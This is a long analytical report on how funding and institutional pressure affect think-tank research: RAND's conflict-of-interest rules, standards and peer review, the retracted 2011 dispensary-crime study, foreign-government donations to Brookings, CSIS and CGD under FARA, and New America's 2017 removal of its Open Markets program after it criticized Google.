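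If she hides the shares and RAND finds out, its lawyers have 60 days to review them and put an interim plan in place. Within 120 days RAND must also check whether her past work on the project was biased and tell the funding agency if it was. She could receive a written warning or lose her job.

The rule also applies to people who could influence a report without writing any of it, including its peer reviewers and the staff who edit and publicize it. A biased reviewer can do as much harm as a biased author, and readers are less likely to know the reviewer's name.

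Its main weakness in protecting independence is that some kinds of income don't count. The economist's salary from RAND is exempt, even though the Medicare agency is paying for her time. So are fees for serving on a government advisory panel. If she had earned $8,000 last year from advising a hospital chain, RAND would have to consider whether that was a conflict, but not if she had earned it on a panel for the Medicare agency. The salary exemption is unavoidable, since otherwise everyone on the project would have a conflict, but it leaves out an analyst's dependence on the sponsor, as the Defense Department's conflict forms do.

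A researcher who disagrees with a finding of conflict can appeal to RAND's general counsel, whose office made the finding. The general counsel also approves any exceptions to the rule, after consulting the vice president of the research division. RAND routinely reports to the funding agency only the conflicts it identifies. It must keep records of its other decisions, but a finding of no conflict gets an outside check only if the Department of Health and Human Services chooses to inquire.

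### The standards

Once the drone study is under way, RAND judges it against its written quality standards, first issued in 1997 and revised in 1999, 2003, 2009 and 2022. The 2022 version, *Standards for High-Quality and Objective Research and Analysis*, has six headings.

| Heading | What researchers should do |
|---|---|
| Engagement | Talk to people with a stake in the research, including those who didn't request it |
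| Inclusion | Take account of all important perspectives and weigh them by the evidence |
| Relevance | Produce timely and useful work on important policy problems |
| Rigor | Use sound methods and draw conclusions that follow from the findings |
| Transparency | Explain the funding, data, assumptions, methods and limitations |
| Legitimacy | Work ethically, avoid conflicts of interest, and stay independent and objective |

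RAND also has guidance on applying the standards when a project starts, while it is in progress, and when the team has a draft.

Independence used to be more prominent in RAND's research standards. *Standards for High-Quality Research*, a blog post (Liao, 2006), reproduces an earlier version that listed nine standards. The last was that research should be "objective, independent, and balanced". RAND explained that it meant "intellectual independence, not financial independence, which RAND usually cannot claim", and that it had adopted strong policies partly to counter any suggestion that its clients' money biased its work.

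The 2022 version of RAND's standards puts independence and objectivity under Legitimacy, along with ethics, fairness and familiarity with the "values and norms" of people with a stake in the research. The client is usually one of them, so a team could meet part of this standard by sharing its client's outlook. The change may have had little effect on RAND's research, since objectivity is still in the title of the standards and RAND still has its conflict-of-interest rules. But the older version stated openly that RAND depends on its clients financially, and it required a reviewer to consider independence separately.

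The two versions also differ on the choice of question. The earlier list began with the standard that researchers should formulate the problem well, in as full a context as possible, and added that a better formulation could itself be a major result. An analyst in Albert Wohlstetter's position, who thought the client had asked the wrong question, could have quoted that standard to his manager. The 2022 version mentions well-formulated questions briefly under Rigor, and under Relevance it allows teams to adapt their questions to new information. But RAND also reworded the standards in 2022 so that it could apply them throughout a project. A reviewer who objects to a narrow question at the start can still get it changed, whereas by the time there is a draft, the team has probably spent most of the money.

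The most important change for forecasts may be in the treatment of assumptions. The earlier list required researchers to identify and defend their major assumptions, and recommended varying them to see whether the results held up. The 2022 version requires them to document assumptions clearly, as far as feasible, and lists "defensible" among many qualities of rigorous work. Under the earlier list, a team forecasting demand for AI data centers would have had to justify its client's figure for efficiency gains, and would have had good reason to show the result with a higher one. Under the 2022 version, the team could meet the requirement on assumptions by reporting the client's figure and its source.

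### Peer review

RAND says that experts inside and outside the organisation peer-review its research. On at least some Air Force studies, Air Force specialists also comment on the draft. RAND has an office for research quality assurance, and its divisions have quality assurance managers.

RAND does not explain in its public summary of its checks who picks the reviewers or who settles disagreements between reviewers and authors. Both affect independence, because whoever controls peer review can use it to protect the client as well as the reader. A manager worried about the Army's reaction to the drone study could choose reviewers known to favor drones, or cite a critical review as a reason to delay the report. RAND once held David Mozingo's prediction of a North Vietnamese offensive in internal review until events proved him right.

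### What the Army may change

RAND sends the finished drone report to the sponsor with a request to publish it. Under the Army's regulation, the sponsor has 30 days to review the report's classification and factual accuracy. It can refuse public release only if the report contains classified, proprietary or sensitive information, or factual errors that RAND has not corrected. The regulation forbids a sponsor to block a report because it criticizes the Army or because the sponsor disagrees with its recommendations.

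This is a much stronger protection than anything in the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which gives a research center no right to publish. If RAND finds that the drone costs twice as much per ton of cargo as a truck, the general who runs the program can't keep the report from the public just because he dislikes it.

He could still resist by arguing that RAND got the cost per flight hour wrong. If the number comes from the Army's records, RAND can check it. If it is an estimate of what the drone will cost in 2035, no record can show who is right, and the regulation does not name anyone to decide whether a disputed number is a factual error. AI forecasts consist largely of such estimates. A forecasting group that copied the Army's rule would need to define a factual error narrowly, so that a client could correct a figure for last year's spending but not a projection for the next decade.

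The sponsor also has some discretion over what counts as "sensitive," because the regulation doesn't define the word. Nor does it specify what happens if the sponsor takes longer than 30 days. The Army's public affairs office must also clear a report before RAND sends it to the Defense Department's archive of technical reports.

The rule on publication does not stop a sponsor from asking RAND to soften a conclusion. At the Arroyo Center, the sponsor reviews a study with the researchers at the beginning, middle and end. These meetings help RAND avoid mistakes, but they also let the sponsor object to a conclusion before the report is finished, when the rule does not yet protect it.

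The regulation also binds only the Army, which can grant exceptions to it or rewrite it. The Air Force's promise of independence in the 1950s may have been in a similar document. The other services and the Department of Homeland Security would each need a comparable rule to give RAND's other centers the same protection.

### Work that the public cannot read

RAND makes most of the public documents it has issued since 1998 free to download, so anyone who doubts one of these studies can usually read it.

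Other work circulates only inside the government. RAND runs a website for Air Force and Space Force staff that holds drafts, informal papers and project information not cleared for public release. The U.S. Air Force's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2014) says Project AIR FORCE results routinely circulate widely within the Defense Department and go to its technical archive.

This gives restricted work some critics. A Navy analyst who reads an Air Force study may be glad to find a mistake in it. But the readers all work within or for the government, and a study that makes a policy look good may have no critical readers if the whole department supports that policy. In 2011 a published study showed how much RAND can depend on outside critics.

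### The study of marijuana dispensaries

In September 2011 RAND published a study suggesting that medical marijuana dispensaries might reduce crime in their neighborhoods, perhaps because most have guards and cameras. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Rand retracts report on pot clinics and crime*, the researchers compared reported crime in the ten days before and the ten days after a city ordinance took effect in June 2010, when at least some of more than 400 illegal dispensaries closed. Crime within 0.3 miles of a closed dispensary rose 59 percent compared with crime near an open one, though the researchers acknowledged a large margin of error.

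The city attorney's office had been arguing in court that dispensaries attract crime. Its lawyers complained that RAND had failed to obtain or accurately report available crime statistics, and they criticized the study's short period and its assumption that the shops had really closed. RAND took the report off its website in October. Retraction Watch's *Report on pot and crime goes up in smoke* (2011) quotes a RAND spokesman saying it was best to remove the report from circulation until the review was complete.

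About two weeks later RAND retracted the study. Its data came from a website that collected reports from about 1,200 law enforcement agencies. The researchers had believed that these included the Los Angeles Police Department, but they did not, so the data left out the police force that would have recorded most of the crime around the city's dispensaries.

RAND (2011) called this "a rare failure of our peer review system". Both an internal and an external review had missed the error. Two reviews are much safer than one if the reviewers make unrelated mistakes. If each has a 70 percent chance of catching an error, both will miss it only 9 percent of the time (0.3 × 0.3). But both sets of reviewers presumably read a draft that described the data as covering Los Angeles. If neither opened the data, both would have missed the gap for the same reason, and so would a third reviewer who worked the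 same way. The website's chief executive told the *Los Angeles Times* that the researchers should have noticed "a huge pocket of no crime data" and that nobody from RAND had contacted him before the study came out.

Anyone who read the draft could have raised some of the lawyers' other complaints without checking the data, by asking whether twenty days were enough or how the researchers knew which shops had closed. RAND retracted the study only because of the missing data, and said it was still considering the other criticisms. Jane Usher, one of the city's lawyers, predicted that police data wouldn't solve the problem because RAND could not establish which shops had been open. RAND promised a new analysis, but added a note in December 2013 that it no longer planned to publish one.

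Supporters of medical marijuana accused RAND of giving in to political pressure when it withdrew the study. The city did pressure RAND, but this led RAND to find an error that justified a retraction regardless of the city's wishes. RAND deserves credit for withdrawing the study publicly within about six weeks of releasing it.

The case is less reassuring about errors that nobody powerful has a reason to look for. The city's lawyers had a court case to win and knew the local crime statistics. A mistake in a study of Army pensions might not attract such critics. Debra Knopman, the RAND vice president responsible for the division, said that RAND issued about 300 reports a year and that she could recall only one other withdrawal in the previous decade, which makes two in roughly 3,000 reports. If 1 percent of those reports had contained an equally serious error, RAND would have withdrawn only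 two of the 30. The low number of withdrawals could mean that RAND makes few serious errors or that people find few of them.

### The questions nobody asks

None of these checks would reveal that RAND had failed to study something important. Peer reviewers read the drafts they are given, and conflict-of-interest rules apply to the people on a project. Most topics start with a client or grantmaker, and RAND says on its website that it tries to understand what its sponsors are "eager to learn about".

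RAND uses donations and its endowment to fund projects it describes as "either too new or too urgent to attract traditional client support". It could also use this money for questions that clients avoid because they expect to dislike the answer, but it doesn't mention that purpose.

The Army does give RAND some room to choose its own questions. The Arroyo Center may spend up to a quarter of its yearly budget on exploratory and supporting work, and the Army's regulation encourages the center's managers to recommend studies. RAND's analysts could use some of this money to examine whether the Army needs its own cargo aircraft, a study the general in charge of drones would be unlikely to request.

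To turn that idea into a full project, they would need a sponsor, a project summary that the sponsor accepts, and approval from the Army's committee. The general in charge of logistics might sponsor it if he thought trucks were a better use of the money. As with the Navy's missile and the Air Force's bomber, a disagreement inside the government would help RAND. If nobody in the Army wanted the study, it might never get past the preliminary stage. Everything RAND did publish on cargo drones could still be accurate, peer-reviewed and free of conflicts of interest.

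Reviewing finished reports also does not bring back questions that RAND itself drops. In the 1960s its managers stopped asking why people joined the Viet Cong and let Leon Gouré ask what the insurgents feared. A careful reviewer could have found the flaws in Gouré's evidence, but reviewing his reports would not have restored the study that his project replaced.

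## Did foreign government money change what think tanks published?

Foreign governments' money gave them access to American officials and influenced what think tanks studied, but the evidence that it changed scholars' conclusions is much weaker. The most serious sign of interference comes from a former scholar who says he had to avoid criticizing the Qatari government at a research center that Qatar was helping to fund.

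Most of the evidence comes from a September 2014 *New York Times* investigation, *Foreign Powers Buy Influence at Think Tanks*. Lipton, Williams and Confessore (2014) counted at least 64 foreign governments, state-controlled bodies and officials that had given money to 28 major American research groups since 2011. They traced $92 million in gifts and commitments over four years, and thought the true total was higher because the groups disclosed so little.

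The reporters obtained many of their documents under Norway's unusually broad open-records laws. They relied more on interviews and public statements for Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. Norway's dealings may therefore look more explicit than those of the other two countries only because its government had to release its files.

### Access

Norway had committed at least $24 million to Washington think tanks over the four years. An internal report commissioned by its foreign ministry explained that a small country has trouble reaching powerful people in Washington, and that "funding powerful think tanks is one way to gain such access". The report added that some think tanks openly said they could serve only the governments that paid them.

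The think tanks' emails and events fit this account. In 2010 Bruce Jones, a senior fellow at Brookings, offered to approach the State Department to help arrange a meeting for a senior Norwegian official. At a Brookings event in 2013, one of Norway's top Arctic officials sat next to the State Department's senior official on the subject. Brooke Williams, one of the three reporters, said in Democracy Now!'s *Think Tanks as Lobbyists* that the Atlantic Council, a foreign policy think tank, had told Norway's state-owned oil company that attending an event would benefit the company's interests.

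The United Arab Emirates gave more than $1 million toward a new headquarters for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another large Washington think tank. It also paid CSIS for a lecture series on the Gulf and for annual trips on which dozens of American security experts heard private briefings from officials there.

This evidence is strong because much of it comes from records that the payers wrote for their own use. The think tanks did not deny that the meetings took place, but they disputed that arranging them was lobbying. John Hamre, CSIS's president, said he never went to the government to represent anybody. It is less clear how much access the money added, because Norway is a NATO ally with an embassy in Washington, and its officials could have met some of the same people without help.

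### Topics

Hamre also gave the best evidence that money shaped what his researchers studied. About 2009, Norway invited him to a presentation on the High North, the Norwegian term for the Arctic, and he recalled having no idea what the term meant. Norway then began paying for an Arctic program at CSIS. In March 2013, scholars there urged the Obama administration to increase its military presence in the region, as Norway wanted. They may have been right, but CSIS would probably not have been studying the question without Norway's money.

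The Center for Global Development (CGD), which studies how rich countries' policies affect poor ones, was already working on forest protection, the subject Norway cared about. Under a 2013 agreement, Norway paid it $5 million. In return, CGD was to press officials at the White House, the Treasury and Congress to double American spending on protecting forests abroad, to $500 million a year. A progress report listed "U.S. policy makers" as the "target group". CGD credited Norway's funding when it helped arrange a meeting with Treasury officials that November, and it got language from the research into a report by a White House advisory commission.

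A government might find this attractive because even a small chance of success could justify the payment. Doubling the budget would add $250 million a year. If Norway valued American spending on forests as highly as its own, its $5 million would pay for itself by raising the chance of a single year's increase by 2 percentage points (0.02 × $250 million = $5 million). Some environmentalists thought Norway's motive was to let its oil companies keep selling fuel for longer. Norway's ambassador called that ridiculous and said his country, which extends into the Arctic, had as much to fear from global warming as almost any other.

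In its *CGD Statement on New York Times Story on Think Tank Funding* (2014), the Center for Global Development (CGD) replied that it had worked on forests long before Norway paid for any of that work. In 2009 it released a tool for tracking forest loss by satellite, and in 2010 it published a book arguing that aid programs should pay for results, an idea that international forest programs were supposed to follow. These dates are good evidence that Norway did not give CGD its opinions. CGD also maintained that funders had no role in publicizing its findings, which is hard to reconcile with an agreement that specified whom to persuade and of what.

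A donor can change a policy debate without changing any scholar's views. Suppose five scholars each write two papers a year on forests, and five others each write two a year on malaria. If a donor pays the forest scholars to write four each, officials will receive 20 papers on forests and 10 on malaria, and forests' share of the papers will rise from half to two-thirds.

### Conclusions

Lipton and colleagues showed that the think tanks' recommendations often matched the donors' wishes, which would also happen if donors looked for think tanks that already agreed with them. The reporters published no evidence that would show money changed a conclusion, such as a draft altered at a donor's request or a scholar who reversed a position after a grant arrived.

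Japan's payments to CSIS show why it is hard to tell whether foreign money changed a think tank's position. A Japanese state trade organization gave CSIS at least $1.1 million over four years. In 2013 a CSIS scholar testified to a Senate committee in favor of a trade agreement that Japan badly wanted. An unnamed Japanese diplomat told the reporters that his country expected a good result from such money, "as it is an investment". Hamre said his researchers backed the agreement because they thought it was good for the American economy. Both could have been telling the truth, since a donor can expect to influence scholars who would have taken the same position anyway.

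Some evidence suggests that donors did not get their way. CGD publishes an index that grades rich countries on how much their policies help development. Devpolicy's *Think tanks peddle influence to foreign powers* cites former CGD researcher David Roodman's point that the center had consistently given Norway very low marks on important parts of the index. This is a better test than the forest work because Norway had reason to dislike the result. But CGD may have found it easier to stay firm on the index than on most other work, since outsiders would notice if a country's marks improved soon after it made a grant.

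The most direct evidence on the other side concerns the Brookings Doha Center, which Brookings ran in Qatar. Saleem Ali, one of its first visiting fellows, told the reporters he had been informed during his job interview that he could not criticize the Qatari government in his papers. When Qatar's foreign ministry announced a revised agreement with Brookings in 2012, it wrote that the center would play its part in "reflecting the bright image of Qatar in the international media". Brookings officials acknowledged that they met regularly with Qatari officials about the center's activities and budget, and a former Qatari prime minister sat on its advisory board.

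Brookings pointed to reports from its Doha center that questioned Qatar's education reforms and criticized Qatar's support for militants in Syria. These reports are evidence against a complete ban on criticizing Qatar, but they don't necessarily contradict Ali's account. He was there in the center's early years, and an unwritten rule could have loosened later or covered only some subjects. Lee Smith, a columnist who had attacked Brookings over the Qatari money, searched its website for anything about Qatar's decision to host the leader of Hamas and found nothing. Smith was a hostile reader, and a think tank can miss a subject for many reasons, but Qatar's relations with Hamas would have been an obvious subject for a Middle East center in Doha.

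If Ali is right, every paper from the center could have been accurate and still left out Qatar's government. An AI forecasting group that took money from a government building data centers could have the same problem. Its forecasts for other countries might be excellent, but it might never ask whether its donor's data centers would find customers.

Donors can also affect who stays at a think tank. Michele Dunne, a former State Department specialist, ran the Atlantic Council's Middle East center, which Bahaa Hariri, a son of a murdered Lebanese prime minister, had paid to create. In 2013 she urged the Senate to suspend military aid to Egypt after its army removed the elected president. Hariri called the Atlantic Council to complain, according to executives with direct knowledge of the events, and Dunne left four months later. The council's chief executive, Frederick Kempe, denied ever acting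 on Hariri's behalf to change her positions and said she left partly because she preferred research to management. Dunne declined to comment. Because Hariri was a private donor and Dunne had already testified, this is weak evidence about foreign governments and no evidence of a changed finding, but her departure could have made her former colleagues more cautious.

An anonymous scholar at Brookings said a donor with apparent ties to the Turkish government had suspended its support after one of the scholar's colleagues criticized Turkey. "It is the self-censorship that really affects us over time," the scholar said.

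### Brookings' reply

Brookings first replied that the article contained "major omissions, distortions, and errors", according to KQED's *U.S. Think Tanks Influenced by Foreign Governments?* (2014). Strobe Talbott, then its president, answered more fully in The New Republic's *Think Tanks Should Take Money From Foreign Governments*, arguing that think tanks "must never work for governments" but may work with them. He wrote that Brookings avoided contract research for governments because it was almost always classified or proprietary, and relied instead on donations with "no strings attached". He thought think tanks should refuse what he called "Jeopardy Research", after the quiz show in which contestants see the answer and supply the question.

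In *Brookings Responds to Tablet Piece on Qatar Funding*, Talbott wrote that Qatar had pledged $14.8 million to support the Doha center and a project on American relations with the Islamic world. He said the pledge covered three years, while the *Times* reported four, so it was worth either $4.9 million or $3.7 million a year. He added that the agreements protected Brookings' scholarship and that all foreign governments together supplied only 9 percent of its budget.

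That percentage is reassuring about Brookings as a whole but much less so about the Doha center. Suppose a think tank with a budget of $100 million gets $9 million from foreign governments, including $4 million from one government for a center that costs $5 million to run. That government supplies 4 percent of the think tank's budget but 80 percent of the center's. Losing the gift would cause the think tank little trouble, but it would threaten the jobs that depend on it.

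Brookings' current rules are stricter than "no strings attached". Its *Donor guidelines* promise to defend scholars' work "even if funders disagree with their findings or conclusions", and its *Research independence and integrity policies* give scholars "the final word" on their research. Brookings will not keep a government's donation anonymous. It considers whether a foreign funder is democratic and has a record of supporting independent research, and it requires foreign funders to accept its rules on independence. These rules would help a scholar whose finding a donor wanted to change, but they would do less for an applicant whose interviewer mentioned an unwritten rule, because he would seem to have agreed to it by accepting the job.

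### A gift and a commissioned study

Talbott was right that contracts often restrict publication, but a contract also names the client and the work to be delivered. Suppose Norway's foreign ministry had hired CGD to estimate how much forest an extra $250 million a year of American money would save, and CGD had published the result with the ministry's name on the cover. Officials who read it would have known who asked the question. CGD would also have met its obligation by delivering the estimate, even if it found that the money would save very little forest.

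A RAND contract ends with a final report. Qatar's gift helped keep a center open, so the center never reached a point where it had fully earned the money, and anything its scholars wrote might affect the next gift.

The Norwegian agreement with CGD named a result that Norway wanted from American policy, as a lobbyist's contract might, but readers of CGD's research could not see that. They could find Norway on the center's list of funders, which covered every grant, gift or contract above 1 percent of its budget, but not the target of $500 million a year.

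### Should the think tanks have registered as foreign agents?

The Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA), which Congress passed in 1938 to counter Nazi propaganda, already provides a way to make such terms public. Mondaq's *FARA's Future*, a guide by the law firm WilmerHale, explains that the act applies to anyone who acts "at the order, request, or under the direction or control" of a foreign government, party, company or individual in order to influence American policy or opinion. The act permits this work but requires such agents to register with the Justice Department and file public reports on their activities, unless they qualify for an exemption.

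Three lawyers who specialize in this area told the *Times* that CGD and Brookings appeared to have done things for Norway that called for registration, and that the activities of CSIS and the Atlantic Council at least raised questions. Brookings' general counsel considered this a misreading of the law. Todd Moss, CGD's chief operating officer, reacted to the emails between CGD and Norway with "Yikes" and said CGD would seek legal advice. Roodman defended CGD's independence but accepted that nobody could simply dismiss the suggestion of a breach.

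Much of the dispute depends on the word "request". William Antholis, Brookings' managing director, defended his colleagues by saying, "The scholars are their own agents." That is a good answer to the charge that Norway dictated their opinions, but a weaker one under FARA, because someone can sincerely believe in protecting forests and still lobby for them at a foreign government's request. According to Mondaq's *FARA And Nonprofits*, nonprofits had long relied on an exemption for work that a foreign government neither directs nor is meant to benefit from. The $5 million agreement would not fit easily within that exemption.

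The law may also give think tanks a reason to keep their agreements vague. A contract that names what a ministry wants in Washington is good evidence of a request, whereas a general gift from the same ministry is not. A think tank that fears having to register is therefore better off with the gift, even though the contract would tell its readers more. (A study that the ministry commissions for its own use raises less of a problem, since it isn't meant to influence Americans.)

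### John Allen and the end of the Doha tie

Brookings later had a more embarrassing dispute over the same law. In June 2022 a court filing that prosecutors seem to have released by mistake showed that the FBI was investigating its president, John Allen, for secretly lobbying for Qatar five years earlier. Allen was a retired Marine general who had commanded the American and NATO forces in Afghanistan.

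Michigan Public's *FBI seizes retired general's data related to Qatar lobbying* (2022) describes the FBI's allegations about Allen. In June 2017, while several of Qatar's neighbors were blockading it, Allen emailed the national security adviser, H. R. McMaster, to say that Qatar wanted an American statement urging restraint. He later traveled to Doha to advise Qatar's rulers. He had proposed a $20,000 "speaker's fee" for the weekend, although he was not giving a speech. The FBI's filing contained no sign that anyone paid the fee, but the FBI also alleged that he was pursuing a multimillion-dollar deal with Qatar for a company while serving on its board.

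Allen denied ever working as Qatar's agent and said he had been trying to prevent a war. He resigned from Brookings within days of the news, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Brookings president resigns after being accused of illegally lobbying for Qatar* (2022). *Feds drop lobbying probe of retired general, lawyer says* (Suderman and Mustian, 2023) quotes Allen's lawyer as saying that the Justice Department had closed the investigation and would bring no charges, which an unnamed law enforcement official confirmed. Two other men in the wider affair, a former ambassador and a political donor, had pleaded guilty to federal charges.

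The allegations concerned Allen's private dealings in the year he became president, and nobody accused him of altering Brookings' research. But the usual defense of donor-funded research, that scholars control their own work, does not cover the outside interests of a think tank's president. A president raises money and speaks to officials, and his outside interests can damage the think tank's reputation as much as a biased report can.

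Brookings had by then stopped taking Qatari money, though the timing is unclear. Brookings says it decided in early 2017 not to renew the funding. But *Qatar and Brookings Center Sign Agreement* (2017), from Qatar's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, announced that a Brookings vice president had signed a new agreement on 14 May that year for a research project on the United States and the Muslim world. Perhaps the agreement covered work the two organisations had already planned, and Brookings had decided only against taking funding beyond that.

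The Doha center outlasted the gift. In September 2021, Brookings (2021) announced that the center would become a separate institution, the Middle East Council on Global Affairs. Brookings presented the change as part of a move away from foreign offices, having already separated from its centers in India and China. It did not mention the controversy over Qatar. It had been more direct about Saudi Arabia, ending its one Saudi research grant in 2018 after the murder of journalist Jamal Khashoggi. Brookings now says that foreign governments typically provide less than 5 percent of its funding.

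### Federal action in 2025 and 2026

The Justice Department has since sent mixed signals about enforcing FARA. In February 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi told prosecutors to bring criminal charges only for conduct resembling "more traditional espionage". She also closed an FBI task force on foreign influence, according to Mondaq's *FARA Enforcement In 2025* (2026). That September President Trump ordered investigations of FARA violations by nongovernmental organisations with close foreign ties, but Bondi did not mention FARA in her instructions for carrying out his order.

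Congress has focused on China. In February 2026 the House Ways and Means Committee held a hearing on foreign influence in American nonprofits. Mondaq's *Congressional Spotlight On FARA* (2026) describes a pending bill that would make certain tax-exempt groups register if they take money from a "foreign country of concern". The phrase seems to mean rivals of the United States, so the bill would probably not cover money from Norway. Critics of Qatar have focused mainly on universities, which report foreign money to the Education Department. *Former administration officials, think tank experts warn Capitol Hill* (Shea, 2026) says those reports show more than $6.6 billion in gifts and contracts from Qatar.

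In August 2026 the Justice Department disclosed that it was considering a final rule that would widen exemptions that companies and law firms often rely on. A month later it reminded the public of the penalties for failing to register. The department has not published the rule, so its effect on think tanks is uncertain. Unless the rule changes what counts as an agent, a think tank could still accept a friendly ministry's gift without registering, as long as the ministry asked for nothing in return. Ali's "no-go zone" might not meet the legal test either, because a funder doesn't need to ask scholars to leave something out if they already know to do so.

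## Why did New America part with its Open Markets program in 2017?

New America told its Open Markets program to leave two days after the program praised a European fine on Google, one of the think tank's largest donors. Barry Lynn, who ran the program, said New America ended it because a donor was angry. Anne-Marie Slaughter, New America's president, blamed his conduct toward colleagues. Her emails suggest she objected mainly because he gave no warning of work that could upset Google, so the donor's money mattered even by her explanation.

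### Google's money at New America

New America opened in Washington in 1999. Eric Schmidt, then head of the software company Novell, was one of its first board members. Cohen (2018), in *Has the New America Foundation Lost its Way?*, quotes him as expecting to disagree with some of New America's ideas. He later ran Google and by 2017 was executive chairman of its parent company, Alphabet. According to New America, he chaired its board from 2008 and then stayed on as chairman emeritus.

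By 2017 Google, Schmidt and his family's foundation had given New America about $21 million over 18 years. That averages roughly $1.2 million a year, or 3 percent of New America's 2016 revenue of $38 million. But the organisation had no endowment, it had moved into a much more expensive building, and its managers expected its net assets to fall by $11 million in 2017. Corporate donors' share of its revenue had risen from 5 percent in 2014 to 12 percent in 2016, and Slaughter hoped to get more money from Google.

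New America's programs raised their own money and passed part of it to the central office. If one program offended a donor, the others could lose funding even though they had no say in what it did.

### The Warren conference

In June 2016 Open Markets held a conference on monopoly at which Senator Elizabeth Warren gave the main speech. Slaughter was about to meet Google's top lobbyist and asked Lynn why he had not given Google or his own colleagues more notice. In his reply, obtained by The Intercept (2017), Lynn wrote that he had told colleagues about the event and had invited another New America program to co-sponsor it. He saw no reason to warn Google, because his team did not normally alert companies to its work and had announced the conference publicly. He had also discouraged Warren from giving the speech at New America's own annual conference, where it might have embarrassed the leadership.

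Slaughter was not satisfied. She wrote to Lynn that New America was trying to expand its relationship with Google, and told him to "just THINK about how you are imperiling funding for others". She also reminded him that she had helped get "11th Hour funding". She may have meant the 11th Hour Project, a program of the Schmidt family's foundation, in which case Lynn's team had benefited from Schmidt's money.

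The quarrel then subsided. New America (2017) released Slaughter's emails a year later and pointed out that, after the conference, it had kept supporting Open Markets and had asked Lynn to respect its norms of transparency and collegiality.

### The summer of 2017

The European Commission's *Antitrust* (2017) announced on 27 June that Google must pay €2.42 billion, about $2.7 billion, for using its search engine to favor its own shopping service. The same day, in New America's *Open Markets Applauds the European Commission's Finding Against Google* (2017), Lynn congratulated the Commission and urged American enforcers to build on its decision by separating ownership of networks from ownership of what companies sell on them, which could have meant breaking up Google.

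According to Lynn, Slaughter soon told him that Schmidt was furious. The *New York Times* later reported that Schmidt had complained to her and that New America had temporarily taken the statement off its website. On 29 June Slaughter told Lynn that Open Markets had to leave. She confirmed this by email the next day, writing that the decision was "in no way based on the content of your work" but also that he was "imperiling the institution as a whole". He had two months to set up the program elsewhere, and the two sides would agree on a "common narrative" in which neither disparaged the other.

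Lynn wrote back that, as he understood their meeting, New America was dropping his team because of Google's response to the statement. On 7 July Slaughter wrote that she was "absolutely not deciding that we must part ways based on any response from Google" and that his behavior had troubled her and his colleagues for over a year.

The *Times* published the story on 30 August, and New America dismissed Lynn the same day. In a statement from New America (2017), Slaughter called the idea that Google had lobbied for the program's removal "absolutely false". She attributed the dismissal to Lynn's "repeated refusal to adhere to New America's standards of openness and institutional collegiality". According to The Intercept's *How I Got Fired From a D.C. Think Tank* (2017), she first called the article false on Twitter, then conceded that the "facts are largely right" but disputed the interpretation.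 A day later New America edited its statement, changing the "claim" she denied to an "implication".

Google's denial was narrower than the one in Slaughter's first tweet. In The Intercept's *Google-Funded Think Tank Fired Google Critics After They Dared Criticize Google* (2017), a company spokesperson said that Schmidt had never threatened to cut off funding and that Google had played no part in closing the program. She would not deny that Schmidt was displeased, but said that "displeasure and pressure are two totally different things".

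### Testing Lynn's account

Lynn heard about Schmidt's complaint secondhand and described it in two ways. In *I Criticized Google. It Got Me Fired. That's Corporate Power* (2017), Lynn wrote that Slaughter had told him Schmidt was threatening to withdraw both his name and his funding. Hot Air's *How Google uses its power to silence critics* (2017) quotes another version of the article, in which Google itself wanted to "sever all ties" with New America.

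Jonathan Soros, co-chair of New America's board, was on Slaughter's side but supported part of this account. He said Schmidt had asked to be removed as chairman emeritus, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Do-Not-Think Tank* (2017). Its author, Christine Rosen, was a New America fellow who resigned over the affair. But Soros also wrote to the staff that Google and Schmidt "did not threaten funding" and had sought no changes to the research, according to the Benton Institute's *New America Chair Says Google Didn’t Prompt Critic’s Ouster*. Lynn's memory of a conversation conflicts with the denials of Google and the board, so whether Schmidt threatened to stop giving remains in dispute. The emails do not show Schmidt asking Slaughter to dismiss anyone.

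Lynn also had a reason to blame Google, since a fight with the company would attract attention to his new organisation. He told the Intercept that New America had "martyr-ized" his team and that the team would grow.

### Testing Slaughter's account

Slaughter could point to considerable evidence that New America tolerated criticism of technology companies. Open Markets had worked there for more than ten years. She had kept it on after the Warren conference, a far bigger event than a press release of about 150 words. New America had also funded the writing of *World Without Mind*, a book by its fellow Franklin Foer about the dangers of large technology companies.

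Foer told Cohen that New America stopped being the main host of his New York book event and asked for a "balanced" panel. Foer later heard that its chief fundraiser, Meredith Hanley, had worried about Google's reaction. New America replied that people at the meeting in question remembered it differently and that the organization had promoted the book heavily.

If Lynn's conduct had troubled Slaughter for over a year, she still has to explain why she acted two days after he praised the fine. She could answer that she acted because he had once again given too little notice of a statement. The statement's reported removal from the website is harder to explain this way, since too little notice is no reason to take down the text.

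Anne-Marie Slaughter's complaint about Lynn's conduct is hard to separate from his criticism of a donor. In the email dismissing his program, she accused him of violating norms on "notice and cooperation when things that one program does affects other programs". A press release about a European fine could hardly affect the rest of New America except by offending a donor. If the fined company had given New America nothing, Lynn's colleagues would have lost nothing and she would have had little to complain about. In this case, a seemingly neutral duty to give notice fell almost entirely on people who criticized donors.

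Slaughter came close to accepting this at a staff meeting on 6 September. In a recording that Cohen obtained, she said New America could not follow the journalists' rule against showing sources what they are writing, because it had relationships with its funders. She thought basic courtesy required giving a funder "a heads-up" when staff knew of "something really bad" for it. Yet she later insisted to Cohen that New America had never had a rule about notifying funders. Lynn had therefore fallen short of an unwritten expectation that he had openly disputed a year earlier.

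Slaughter had also acted on a prospective donor's complaint before. The chief executive of Sakti3, a battery company, had raised the possibility of funding New America while objecting to a fellow's reporting on the company. Slaughter passed the objections to the fellow's editor and later apologized to the fellow.

The most likely explanation combines the two accounts. Slaughter probably did find Lynn difficult to work with, largely because he would not give Google special consideration as a donor. Her irritation was long-standing, and his statement and Schmidt's anger then led to his dismissal. This could have happened without any threat from Schmidt.

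### Why no rule was broken

Nobody had commissioned Lynn's statement, and Google had no contract with him. The Army's rule against blocking critical RAND reports would not have helped him, because his statement was already public. He lost his place at New America, and no contract clause protected his position there.

A donor may not need to ask a think tank to close a program. Suppose, hypothetically, that a donor gives $1.2 million a year to several programs, and the president thinks an angry phone call has raised the chance of losing that money from 5 to 30 percent. The expected loss rises by 0.25 × $1.2 million = $300,000 a year. If the program that angered the donor contributes $150,000 a year to the central office, closing it appears to save money, and the donor can truthfully deny making a threat. This calculation leaves out the damage to the organisation's reputation, but that damage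 is small if the program leaves quietly, as it would have under a "common narrative".

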